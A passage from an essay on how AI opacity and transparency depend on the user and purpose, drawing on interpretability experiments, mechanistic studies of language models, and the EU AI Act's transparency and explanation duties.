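Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the clear model then corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the difference between the clear model and the black box almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. These results support the suspicion, since the note added no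 information about the model and only directed people's attention.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients of the clear model were worse at predicting the model's output than participants in the other conditions, at least half of whom had seen no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments. Most researchers would call a linear model with eight features transparent, but for laypeople with a few seconds for each apartment, the coefficients seem to have taken up attention without giving much access.

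The experiment by Slack and colleagues isolates time and arithmetic more directly. They gave 1,000 people three kinds of model in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a small neural network. The data were artificial and the features were named with letters, so knowledge of a subject couldn't help. Participants first worked out the output for one input, using worksheets for the logistic regression and the neural network. They then had to say what would happen to the output if one input value changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who had passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best.

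| Model | Correct output | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People calculated the network's output about as well as the logistic regression's, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But they were clearly worse at predicting how the network would respond to a change. This fits the distinction between having all the steps of a calculation, which the worksheet supplied, and knowing what each part contributes, which the "what if" question came closer to testing.

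Slack and colleagues conclude that people couldn't answer "what if" questions about the network better than by guessing. This conclusion is stronger than the data support. They corrected their results for 28 statistical tests, a reasonable precaution that makes small effects hard to detect. Without the correction, 499 right answers out of 930 would be unlikely from guessing alone. It is safer to conclude that any understanding of the network was slight.

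People took longer on all three tasks when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell only for the trees, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of operation counts. Slack and colleagues summarise six earlier studies with 900 participants, in which Lage and colleagues found that more complex sets of if-then rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. If people can take as long as they like, complexity may slow them down before it makes them less accurate.

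Technical training evidently doesn't stop people from reading too much into numbers. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceive several kinds of explanation. Both groups put unwarranted faith in explanations that consisted of numbers, and both found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended. Experience with machine learning may even create new mistakes, since it sets up expectations that can make people rely on explanations too much or too little (*Sensible AI*, 2022).

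Ehsan and colleagues measured perceptions, so their results don't show how much access each group had. A trained data scientist may trust a number for bad reasons and still be far better at finding out where it came from than someone without that training.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

User capacities can change, and the best test of whether training can extend them to something new comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

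They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of numbers with one for each internal value in some layer of the network. Each vector had to satisfy constraints on the positions, or sequences of positions, in which the concept should appear. They chose the vector that met these constraints with the smallest ‖v‖₁ = Σᵢ|vᵢ|, because keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero and leaves only those that matter. They then discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn from examples, and concepts that added nothing to what they found in records of human games.

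The grandmasters saw chess puzzles rather than vectors. They first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each of them attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and the same number afterwards. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the smallest improvement was one puzzle.

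In one position from the first round, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would have first moved it further, to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's position, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four early puzzles on this concept but found it in two of the four later ones. Another concept, which involved using an advantage in space while behind in material, was not successfully taught. A grandmaster who had chosen AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle failed to do so in a later one.

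The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the players would have improved from practice alone. The later puzzles may also have been easier. But the scoring may understate what they learned, because grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something more familiar.

Schut and colleagues knew where each concept lay in the network but had to rely on grandmasters to explore what it meant on the board. The grandmasters learned something about how the concept affected play, but nothing about where it lay in the network. Full epistemic access requires both kinds of knowledge, so neither group had it. The grandmasters' progress also depended on a lifetime of chess. A machine-learning engineer who hardly played, or a beginner with unlimited time, would probably have learned little from the same lines of moves.

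### Definitions with a user and tests without one

Some technical work on new kinds of model now defines opacity relative to a user. In an appendix, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) defines causal and semantic opacity for a user A. Causal opacity is, roughly, difficulty in understanding the causal structure behind a model's decisions. Alberto Termine, one of the paper's senior authors, also developed the taxonomy of opacity with Facchini.

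De Felice and colleagues build on models that first translate an input into concepts that people have words for, then use those concepts to make a prediction. A standard model of this kind treats every concept as a direct cause of the result. If it predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a user might wrongly conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk. De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts in a graph that shows which affects which. An algorithm proposes links from data, and a language model with access to scientific texts helps to determine their direction or remove them. The resulting model calculates each concept as a weighted sum of the concepts that lead to it.

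In experiments on a biological dataset with 17 true causal links, the language model's help reduced wrong links from 17 to 7. In an artificial hiring task, blocking one route through the graph completely removed the influence of a person's attractiveness on the decision, which none of the comparison models achieved. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary neural network.

These main experiments had no human participants. In some of them, the researchers simulate a user who corrects the model by replacing a predicted concept with its true value. This user knows the true value of every concept involved and never makes a mistake. The results table marks each model as semantically transparent or not, with no mention of which users it is transparent to.

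In *Causality Problems in Machine Learning Systems*, Termine and Primiero (2024) distinguish causal opacity from causal reliability. A model is causally reliable if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with causes in the world. Researchers can test this without users, because it is a relation between the model and the world. The experiments by De Felice and colleagues are therefore enough for part of what they want to show. But they also say that their models are more interpretable, and by their own definitions of opacity, interpretability depends on a user.

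One reason to test this with people is that, although the weighted sums are simple, a separate neural network sets new weights for each input. A doctor could read how much "smoker" contributed to one patient's result, but the figure might be different for the next patient, and she couldn't see why. She could still see from the graph which concepts can influence which. To find out how much this helps, researchers could give some doctors the graph and others a standard concept model, then ask both groups what would happen to the predicted cancer risk if the patient stopped coughing.

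## Why systems are rarely fully opaque or fully transparent

A system is fully transparent to a user only if she has access to every relevant element, and fully opaque only if she has access to none, so both extremes become less likely as the number of elements grows. Suppose that she has an independent 80 per cent chance of access to each element. With five elements, she has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of access to all of them and about a 0.03 per cent chance (0.2⁵) of access to none. With 20 elements, her chance of access to all of them falls to about 1 per cent.

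In practice the chances aren't independent. If the bank keeps its points table in a locked drawer, every row is hidden at once, and anyone with the key can see them all. To explain why the extremes are rare, we also have to consider what outsiders can usually find out and what insiders usually lack.

### What outsiders can find out

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes what people know about FICO, a company that produces credit scores in the United States. According to FICO's technical report, its models are logistic regressions, and their features include the average age of a person's accounts, the number of late payments and the debt ratio. The company also suggests guides for improving one's rating. A borrower who owes $2,000 against a credit limit of $5,000 uses 40 per cent of her credit. If she gets the limit raised to $8,000 and spends no more than before,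 she uses 25 per cent, and her score should rise. She has never seen the weights, but she knows that the ratio is an input and which way it moves the score, so she has access to an element she needs to control her score. Lipton worries that such tricks may make the score a worse predictor, because they don't make anyone better able to repay.

Even when a company publishes nothing about its system, an outsider may still be able to test it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* discusses LIME, a program that automates such tests. LIME takes one case, runs the system on many slightly different versions of it, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. If the system has diagnosed flu, for example, a doctor may see a short list such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". The system doesn't make such a list itself, because it calculates with hundreds or thousands of small factors.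 Creel still counts the list as a gain in transparency because it shows which inputs mattered for this patient, but it doesn't show how the system treats other patients.

An outsider often also knows what kind of training the developers used. Even if the applicant knows only that the bank fitted its network to past loans, she knows what the training sample is for.

This argument is weaker when the user wants to explain a decision. Creel points out that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, inputs and outputs aren't enough, because an explanation must identify the parts of a mechanism and how they affect one another. If the applicant wanted to explain her refusal in this way, most of the relevant elements would lie inside the network, and she might have access to none of them. A system is therefore more likely to be fully opaque to someone who wants to describe its mechanism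 than to someone who wants to predict or influence its decisions.

### Simple models that defeat a reader

Full transparency is "usually impossible to fulfill", according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023). The most obvious obstacle is size, which affects simple kinds of model as well as neural networks.

Lipton says a model is simulatable only if a person can work through it in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but suggests that the limits of human cognition restrict the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate a minute from nearly 17 hours. But nobody could work through a model with a billion steps in a reasonable time, whatever its type. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable,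 and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Every step in a linear model with 10,000 features has the same simple form, but the clerk who needed about twelve and a half hours for the multiplications in the bank's network would need almost 28 hours for this model.

Lipton also notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work of using it. In the bank's ten-level tree, the clerk needs only ten of up to 1,023 tests for each applicant, so he can follow a single case without knowing the whole tree. Creel makes a similar objection to definitions based on tracing a path from input to output. If one traceable path were enough, a program would count as transparent even when someone could follow only the path to its error message.

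Long rule lists have the same problem. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes that nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of rules, however simple each one is. It also describes an even simpler method, which finds the most similar past case and copies its outcome. This rule is easy to understand, but if the bank used it, the clerk would have to compare the new applicant's five features with those of 20,000 earlier borrowers. At ten seconds each, these 100,000 comparisons would take him about 278 hours.

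A reader can misinterpret a single weight even in a short linear model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. Suppose the vaccine halves everyone's risk, from 20 to 10 per cent for old people and from 4 to 2 per cent for young people, and that 90 per cent of vaccinated people but only 10 per cent of unvaccinated people are old. The overall rate of flu is then 9.2 per cent among the vaccinated and 5.6 per cent among the unvaccinated. The weight on vaccination will therefore raise the predicted risk if the model leaves out age, and lower it if the model includes age. A reader who sees only this weight knows how it moves the prediction, but can't tell whether the vaccine works.

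Lipton compares large models of a simple type with small networks, so his argument doesn't show that the type of model makes no difference. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people were clearly worse at predicting how a small network would respond to a change than how a logistic regression would. Linear models also have an advantage in training, because, as Lipton says, we can prove that it will converge to a unique solution, and we have no such guarantee for modern deep networks. A linear model with 10,000 features may thus be transparent to a statistician in how training arrived at its weights but opaque to her in what they jointly do.

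### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. A system is functionally transparent to people who know which algorithm it carries out, and structurally transparent to people who understand how its code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. She argues that each form can occur without the others and that fully removing opacity requires all three.

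The computer proof of the four colour theorem has two of the forms of transparency but lacks the third. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken proved it in 1977 by having a computer check 1,834 basic maps, which took more than a month. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* classes both the algorithm and the code as transparent in Creel's sense, because the program checks each map just as Appel and Haken would have done. But no person can go through the whole run step by step. If mathematicians trained a neural network to assess the same maps, they might know at any moment which map it was processing, but they generally couldn't explain how it reached its result.

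Someone can know a system's algorithm without understanding its code. Creel describes how cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't known about. The reverse can happen with large climate models, where programmers often add local fixes, or "kludges", that make the model work but have no theoretical justification. Someone may be able to read every line of such a fix and still not know what algorithm the whole model now follows.

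Run transparency covers the hardware. Creel's example is a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays can change single bits in the stored data. Changing one bit can have a large effect. A computer stores an income of €40,000 as the binary number 1001110001000000, and if the first digit changes to 0, the income becomes €7,232. In the bank's points table, the applicant would drop from 10 points to 2. An auditor could read all of the table and the code without finding the cause.

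The data are also part of the run. When Google researchers made images showing the features a network used to recognize dumbbells, they found pieces of arms attached to the dumbbells. They suspected that every dumbbell in the training images had an arm holding it. They had learned something about the training images, but they still couldn't say which neurons to change. Creel says researchers usually solve such problems by retraining with better pictures.

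Each of Creel's forms of transparency adds relevant elements that a user may lack. The data scientist and the auditor both have the bank's code, but neither knows what algorithm the finished network follows or what happened to each bit on the server. Even with a complete description of the set-up, they might be unable to foresee the result of training, as Stein and Raidl showed.

Greif also rejects a single verdict on a whole model, because he thinks transparency comes in degrees and applies differently to different levels. On his view, a calculation that nobody can follow matters only as far as it affects what a user needs to know. He compares most deep networks with models of "predictive processing", the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Researchers design the parts of these models to match supposed steps in the brain, while developers of deep networks mostly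 aim at good results and leave open what the parts correspond to. Greif concludes that the difference in transparency comes mainly from the purpose of modelling rather than the computation. This comparison is strictly about link opacity, since it concerns what a model can teach us about the brain, but his point about levels also applies to access.

### Why there is no bottom level

Full transparency may seem impossible for any system if every level contains further elements. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (Mandischer, Atanasyan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on modelling people who work with machines, discusses this worry and cites R. Glanville's 1982 article "Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out". It gives the example of a rope, which we normally say transmits the force when we pull an object, although what really happens is an interaction between subatomic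 particles. Mandischer and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a model only within fixed boundaries and at a fixed level of detail.

In the definition of access opacity, the user's purpose determines which elements of a system are relevant. A person who wants to move a crate needs to know whether the rope will hold, but she doesn't need to know about the rope's particles. Without a purpose, we couldn't say where the list of relevant elements ends.

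In *Living with Opaque Technologies*, Cacciatori, Fenoglio and Kazim (2023) argue more generally that total transparency is unlikely. They draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that some human knowledge stays in the background of attention and that people can't fully put it into words. They find something similar in neural networks. Engineers may program a robot to ride a bicycle, for example, but its skill depends on distributed processes that nobody observes directly.

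This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that full transparency is impossible. Engineers can record every weight and sensor reading in the robot, whereas Polanyi had no such record of a cyclist's brain. Full transparency also requires access only to what is relevant for a given purpose. Someone who wants to stop the robot safely may only need to know where the switch is and what it does.

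### A profile over elements

We can describe a user's access more precisely by noting, for each relevant element, whether she knows its location and whether she knows its role. Each element then has four possible entries: both, location only, role only, or neither. Five elements give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles. The user has full transparency in only one of them, where every entry is "both". She faces full opacity in 3⁵ = 243 profiles, where every entry is one of the three that fall short of access. The technician who only moves the network's files and a complete stranger both have profiles in this group, although they need different kinds of help.

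Mandischer and colleagues describe an observer's knowledge as a "transparent region" within an otherwise opaque system. Two observers' regions may be the same size but cover different parts of the system, so a profile describes their knowledge better than a single number. For example, the loan officer knows the threshold, while the auditor knows the input format. If we recorded only that each knows three elements out of five, we couldn't tell which of them to ask about a strange score.

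### How much of a language model researchers can trace

Research on the internal parts of large language models shows that these models are no longer fully opaque to specialists, despite their many weights. However, the results cover much less than whole models.

One approach is to redescribe a trained model using a new set of features, chosen so that only a few are active at a time, and then trace how these features influence one another. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are an example. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that such methods get readable results by abstracting away complex computations that researchers only partly understand. A graph may therefore reflect the chosen features as well as the model's mechanism. Gao and colleagues work at OpenAI and propose a rival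 method, but their objection identifies a real gap, because a user who knows what a feature does may not know which weights produce it.

Gao and colleagues instead train models to be easier to trace from the start. They force most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They test the models on 20 simple Python programming tasks. For each task, they search for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that can still do the task when they replace every other part's activity with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

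One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that becomes active at any quotation mark and another whose value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model has to close the text, a later part finds where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from that position, and this value determines the closing mark.

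Another circuit decides how many square brackets the model needs to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and closes two levels if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among ten pieces of text give an average of 2/10 = 0.2, but among 40 pieces they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Long lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. This is good evidence of access, because the researchers used their knowledge of what the parts do to correctly predict cases they hadn't yet tried.

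Gao and colleagues analyzed only three of the 20 tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, and some of the components do respond to other things in ordinary text. Gao and colleagues also report that it is hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Their attempts to use sparse models to explain existing ordinary ones are preliminary.

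A circuit shows what some weights do for one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across all the text a model deals with. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose descriptions of those places. To test a description, they switched the weight back on only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

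recovery = 1 − (error with the weight on only in the described places − normal error) / (error with the weight off everywhere − normal error)

Suppose the normal error is 2.00 and rises to 2.10 with the weight off everywhere. If the error is 2.01 with the weight on only in the described places, recovery is 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9. The researchers also switched the weight on only where the description did not apply, which should repair almost nothing. Recovery had to be at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and the description could not apply to more than half of all positions. It then had to pass reliably on new text.

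| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The tested weights came from only one type of layer, and some of the weights without a description had almost no measurable effect. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed. The method also only shows when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge is less than a full understanding of what the weight does.

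These percentages depend on which weights we count. About 99 per cent of the weights in the first model are zero, and we know that a zero weight contributes nothing. If 15 per cent of the other weights had reliable descriptions, we could say that we understand 99.15 per cent of the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rightly leave the zeros out.

The Jacobian lens, by contrast, works on a commercial model. Anthropic's interpretability team described it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. The team measured how a small change to h in layer ℓ affects the list in the final layer, at that position and all later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix for each layer:

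J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Multiplying h by this matrix and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words that the internal state tends to make the model produce, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word appeared in the instructions or the answer.

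The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly uninterpretable. It also misses most of the model's features. In a shorter account of the work, Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the representations the lens does capture, the model could still converse normally but lost its more demanding abilities. The lens therefore reveals something that matters for complex reasoning, but not most of what produces grammar and simple facts.

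One study measures the size of circuits, another the predictability of single weights, and another the words that internal states favour, so we can't combine their results into a percentage for how much of a language model people understand. Each result rules out full opacity for the researchers who used the method, but none comes close to full transparency for somebody who wants to explain everything a model does.

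### Three users of a language model

Suppose a language model summarises a loan contract and leaves out the fee for early repayment. Three people who use similar models want to explain this mistake and prevent it from recurring. A member of the public uses a closed service through a website. An outside researcher has downloaded a model with open weights and runs it on her own computer. A developer works at the company that trained the model and has its weights, data and logs.

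| Element | Member of the public | Outside researcher | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and summary | Location and role | Location and role | Depends on whether the company keeps conversations |
| Instructions added to the user's text | Neither | Location and role | Location and role |
| Individual weights | Neither | Location, few roles | Location, few roles |
| Training data | General role only | General role only | Location, few individual roles |
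| Course of training | General role only | General role only | Full record, few roles |

A member of the public who uses a service to summarize a contract can edit the contract and ask again. If the first summary left out a fee, and the next one includes it once she moves it to the first page, she has learned that its position matters. She can also test the service on contracts whose fees she already knows. But she can't see the instructions that the company adds to her request. Companies can change these instructions without warning, as a reader with experience in operations research pointed out in a comment on Schliesser's essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026). Her test results may be out of date a week later.

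The outside researcher writes any added instructions herself, and nobody changes her copy of the model. She can read and alter every weight. She can also use new methods soon after their publication. Jacobian-lens results for open models are available online, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, she can read that too. Another of Schliesser's readers used such a text to find out why a model had accepted some romantic stories that a filter was perhaps meant to reject. The model was applying a rule against explicit sex, and the stories contained none. The reader added that these texts aren't guaranteed to be understandable. Another reason for caution is that explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

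The developer can search the training data for contracts and look for summaries that omit fees. She can also retrain part of the model and compare the results. But she can't read all the data, and she knows the role of only a small share of the weights. Schliesser says that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time, and he compares language models unfavourably with aircraft, whose flight recorders help investigators reconstruct a crash. The comparison is only partly right, because a developer who has kept the request, the version of the model and its settings can usually repeat the calculation closely and record every number in it, which no crash investigator can do with a flight. She still has no way to tell which of those numbers explain the missing fee.

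The system is neither fully opaque nor fully transparent to any of the three. Even the developer doesn't always have everything that the other two have. If the company deletes conversations to protect privacy, the member of the public still has the contract and the faulty summary, and the developer has neither. For a different purpose, such as checking whether this one summary is correct, the member of the public needs only the contract and the summary, and so has a better profile than the developer.

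### Cases at the limit

The extremes are rare, but a few cases do reach them for some purposes. Suppose that the bank replaces both its models with a list of three rules:

1. If the applicant missed more than two payments in the past two years, refuse.
2. If the applicant's debt is greater than their yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

A trained loan officer knows how the bank counts missed payments, what it includes in debt and income, and that she must apply its list of rules in order. She has full transparency if she wants to know what the list implies for any applicant, because she has access to every relevant element. She doesn't have full transparency if she wants to explain why the limit is two missed payments and not three, because she would need to know about the data or the people behind the rule. She also lacks it if she has to predict what the bank's computer will print,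 since a programming error or a changed bit could produce a different answer.

A very small neural network can be fully transparent as well. Creel mentions the perceptron, an early type of network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if she has missed no payments and 0 otherwise. A network that approves applicants when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 approves only those who meet both conditions. If we lower the threshold to 0.5, it approves anyone who meets at least one. A user who understands this can explain and predict every decision, and can change the rule at will. But she can't explain from the finished network why training produced these particular numbers. The rule 2x₁ + 2x₂ > 3, for example, gives the same decisions as x₁ + x₂ > 1.5.

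Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit is close to fully transparent for a user who wants to predict how the model will close the kinds of quoted text they tested. The network as a whole isn't fully transparent, because the circuit's parts have other connections that nobody has traced. A user who wants to remove the circuit without affecting anything else would need to know what those connections do.

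At the other extreme, a person may not know that a system exists. An applicant receives a refusal letter signed by a bank manager, assumes that the manager made the decision, and wants to know what to change before she applies again. She may guess correctly that missed payments count against her, but she can't locate anything in a system she has never heard of. By the definition, the system is fully opaque to her for this purpose. It could stop being fully opaque if the letter included one sentence saying that a computer program had scored her application and that missed payments had lowered the score.

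Mandischer and colleagues hold that a system with no observer stays opaque. On the relational view, opacity requires a user, so a program that affects nobody and that nobody deals with is neither opaque nor transparent. The applicant is different because the decision affects her and she has something to find out, even though she doesn't know what to ask about. Many people may be in her position, and they can't report systems they don't know about. The claim that full opacity is rare is therefore well supported only for people who know they are dealing with a system.

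## What it means to require transparency for a given user

An instruction to "make the system transparent" doesn't tell a bank what to do. Opacity is a relation O(s, u, p) between a system, a user and a purpose, so an instruction that names only the system leaves two places empty. We could fill them in two ways:

- Some user and some purpose: ∃u ∃p ¬O(s, u, p)
- Every user and every purpose: ∀u ∀p ¬O(s, u, p)

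A transparency requirement has to specify who should understand the system and for what purpose. If being transparent to one user for one purpose were enough, the bank's neural network would already meet the requirement, because it is transparent to the loan officer when she only has to type in an application. Hardly any system could be transparent to every user for every purpose.

### User, purpose and elements

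Once we know the user and the purpose, we can in principle work out which elements are relevant. But a rule that stops there leaves this judgment to the company, which may choose whatever is cheapest to publish. A complete demand therefore also names the elements to open. For two of the people who deal with the bank's network, it could look like this:

| | Refused applicant | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
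| Purpose | Find out what to change before reapplying | Look for unfair treatment of some group |
| Elements to open | The threshold, and how her score responds to changes she can make | The origin of the training data, and how the features combine for different groups |
| What the bank could provide | Her score, the threshold, and her score after a few possible changes | A note on who is missing from the sample, and records of applicants' groups |
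| Test of success | She can pick out the changes that would lead to approval | She can find an unfair rule that somebody has planted in a copy of the network |

If the applicant had not missed a payment, she would have scored 0.93 instead of 0.84 and been approved. The bank counts a missed payment for two years, so if she missed hers 14 months ago, she can expect approval in ten months, as long as nothing else gets worse. She needs none of the 4,480 weights because, for her purpose, understanding "how the features combine" only requires a few facts about her own case.

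The auditor needs to know more. She can run the scoring program on as many invented applicants as she likes, but the five features don't include ethnic origin. To find out whether the network disadvantages an ethnic minority, she has to know which real applicants belong to that minority, and the bank may never have recorded their ethnic origin.

The table includes a test because the bank could disclose all of this without giving either of them access.

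### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest transparency duties on high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles complete the demand in different ways:

| Article | User | Purpose | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer, who uses the system | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | Accuracy, limitations, input data, planned changes and others |
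| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Its capacities and limitations, and its operation |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | Not stated in the article | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*, consolidated wording of 27 July 2026). Its provider, usually the developer, must also supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The article requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret and use the output, not full transparency, and its list of what the instructions must contain doesn't mention anything like individual weights.

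A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, so the deployer here is the bank, not the loan officer. If the data scientist understands the instructions, the bank could call them comprehensible even though the officer can't follow them.

Article 14 partly closes this gap, because it concerns individual people. It requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank can therefore meet part of this requirement by training the officer, without changing the network.

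Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. But an explanation that is meaningful for one purpose can be useless for another. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, the applicant can challenge the refusal once she learns that the record counted against her. A letter that told her only how much more she would have to earn would help her reapply, but she would not learn about the mistake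 from it.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. It covers only some high-risk systems, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent right.

Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, reports that the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. These dates cover Articles 13 and 14, whose wording the Omnibus did not change. For Article 86, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but may not take the Omnibus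 into account.

### Disclosures that don't reach their audience

The GDPR also requires transparency for a particular user. Organisations must process personal data transparently "in relation to the data subject", the person whom the data describe. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency you can trust* that providing the information the GDPR requires may not achieve what people want from transparency.

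Disclosing information may not be enough, because people must also be able to judge the risks of an automated decision and challenge it themselves. Google and Facebook let users download the data the companies hold about them, but the files can be too large and awkwardly formatted for a layperson to use. Disclosure can also be selective. Felzmann and colleagues found that Google's privacy policy described in detail which data the company collected but was very vague about how it used them. Even a person who fully understands a disclosure may be unable to act on it if all her devices depend on the same company.

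People in different positions also want different things from transparency. Felzmann and colleagues adapt a list by Adrian Weller in which a user may want to challenge a credit decision and a regulator may want to audit one in detail. A deployer may want users to feel comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system. An explanation designed for the deployer's purpose could fully achieve it without helping the user challenge the decision.

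Felzmann and colleagues summarise 11 studies of how transparency affects users, and find the results mixed. Explaining film recommendations made people more willing to accept them but didn't improve their performance, and explanations of online advertisements made people uneasy if they were too vague or too specific. But most of these studies measured trust, acceptance or satisfaction, none of which shows whether people gained access to anything. Two studies that looked at understanding had more encouraging results. Lim and Dey (2009) found that telling people why a system had or hadn't done something improved their understanding and performance, and Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that sound and complete explanations worked best.

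In two studies of Facebook, most participants didn't even know that an algorithm selected the posts in their news feed (63 per cent in one study and more than half in the other). For these people, a single sentence telling them this could be more useful than a detailed account of the algorithm.

Felzmann and colleagues propose a "relational" view of transparency, meaning a relation between the provider and the user. They treat disclosure as an act of communication that is valuable partly because it signals a willingness to be accountable. That may be a good reason to trust a company, but it doesn't replace access. The applicant may find a friendly letter reassuring and still not know what to change. Felzmann and colleagues also warn that companies can pretend to be open, and they want outside enforcement to back up transparency.

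### When an update changes the answer

The applicant who waits ten months for her missed payment to lapse may find that the bank has since retrained its network. In 2025, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley called this kind of problem "update opacity". It occurs when experts can't say, upon inspection, why in general the current version of a model gives output y for input x when an earlier version gave a different output, z, for the same input.

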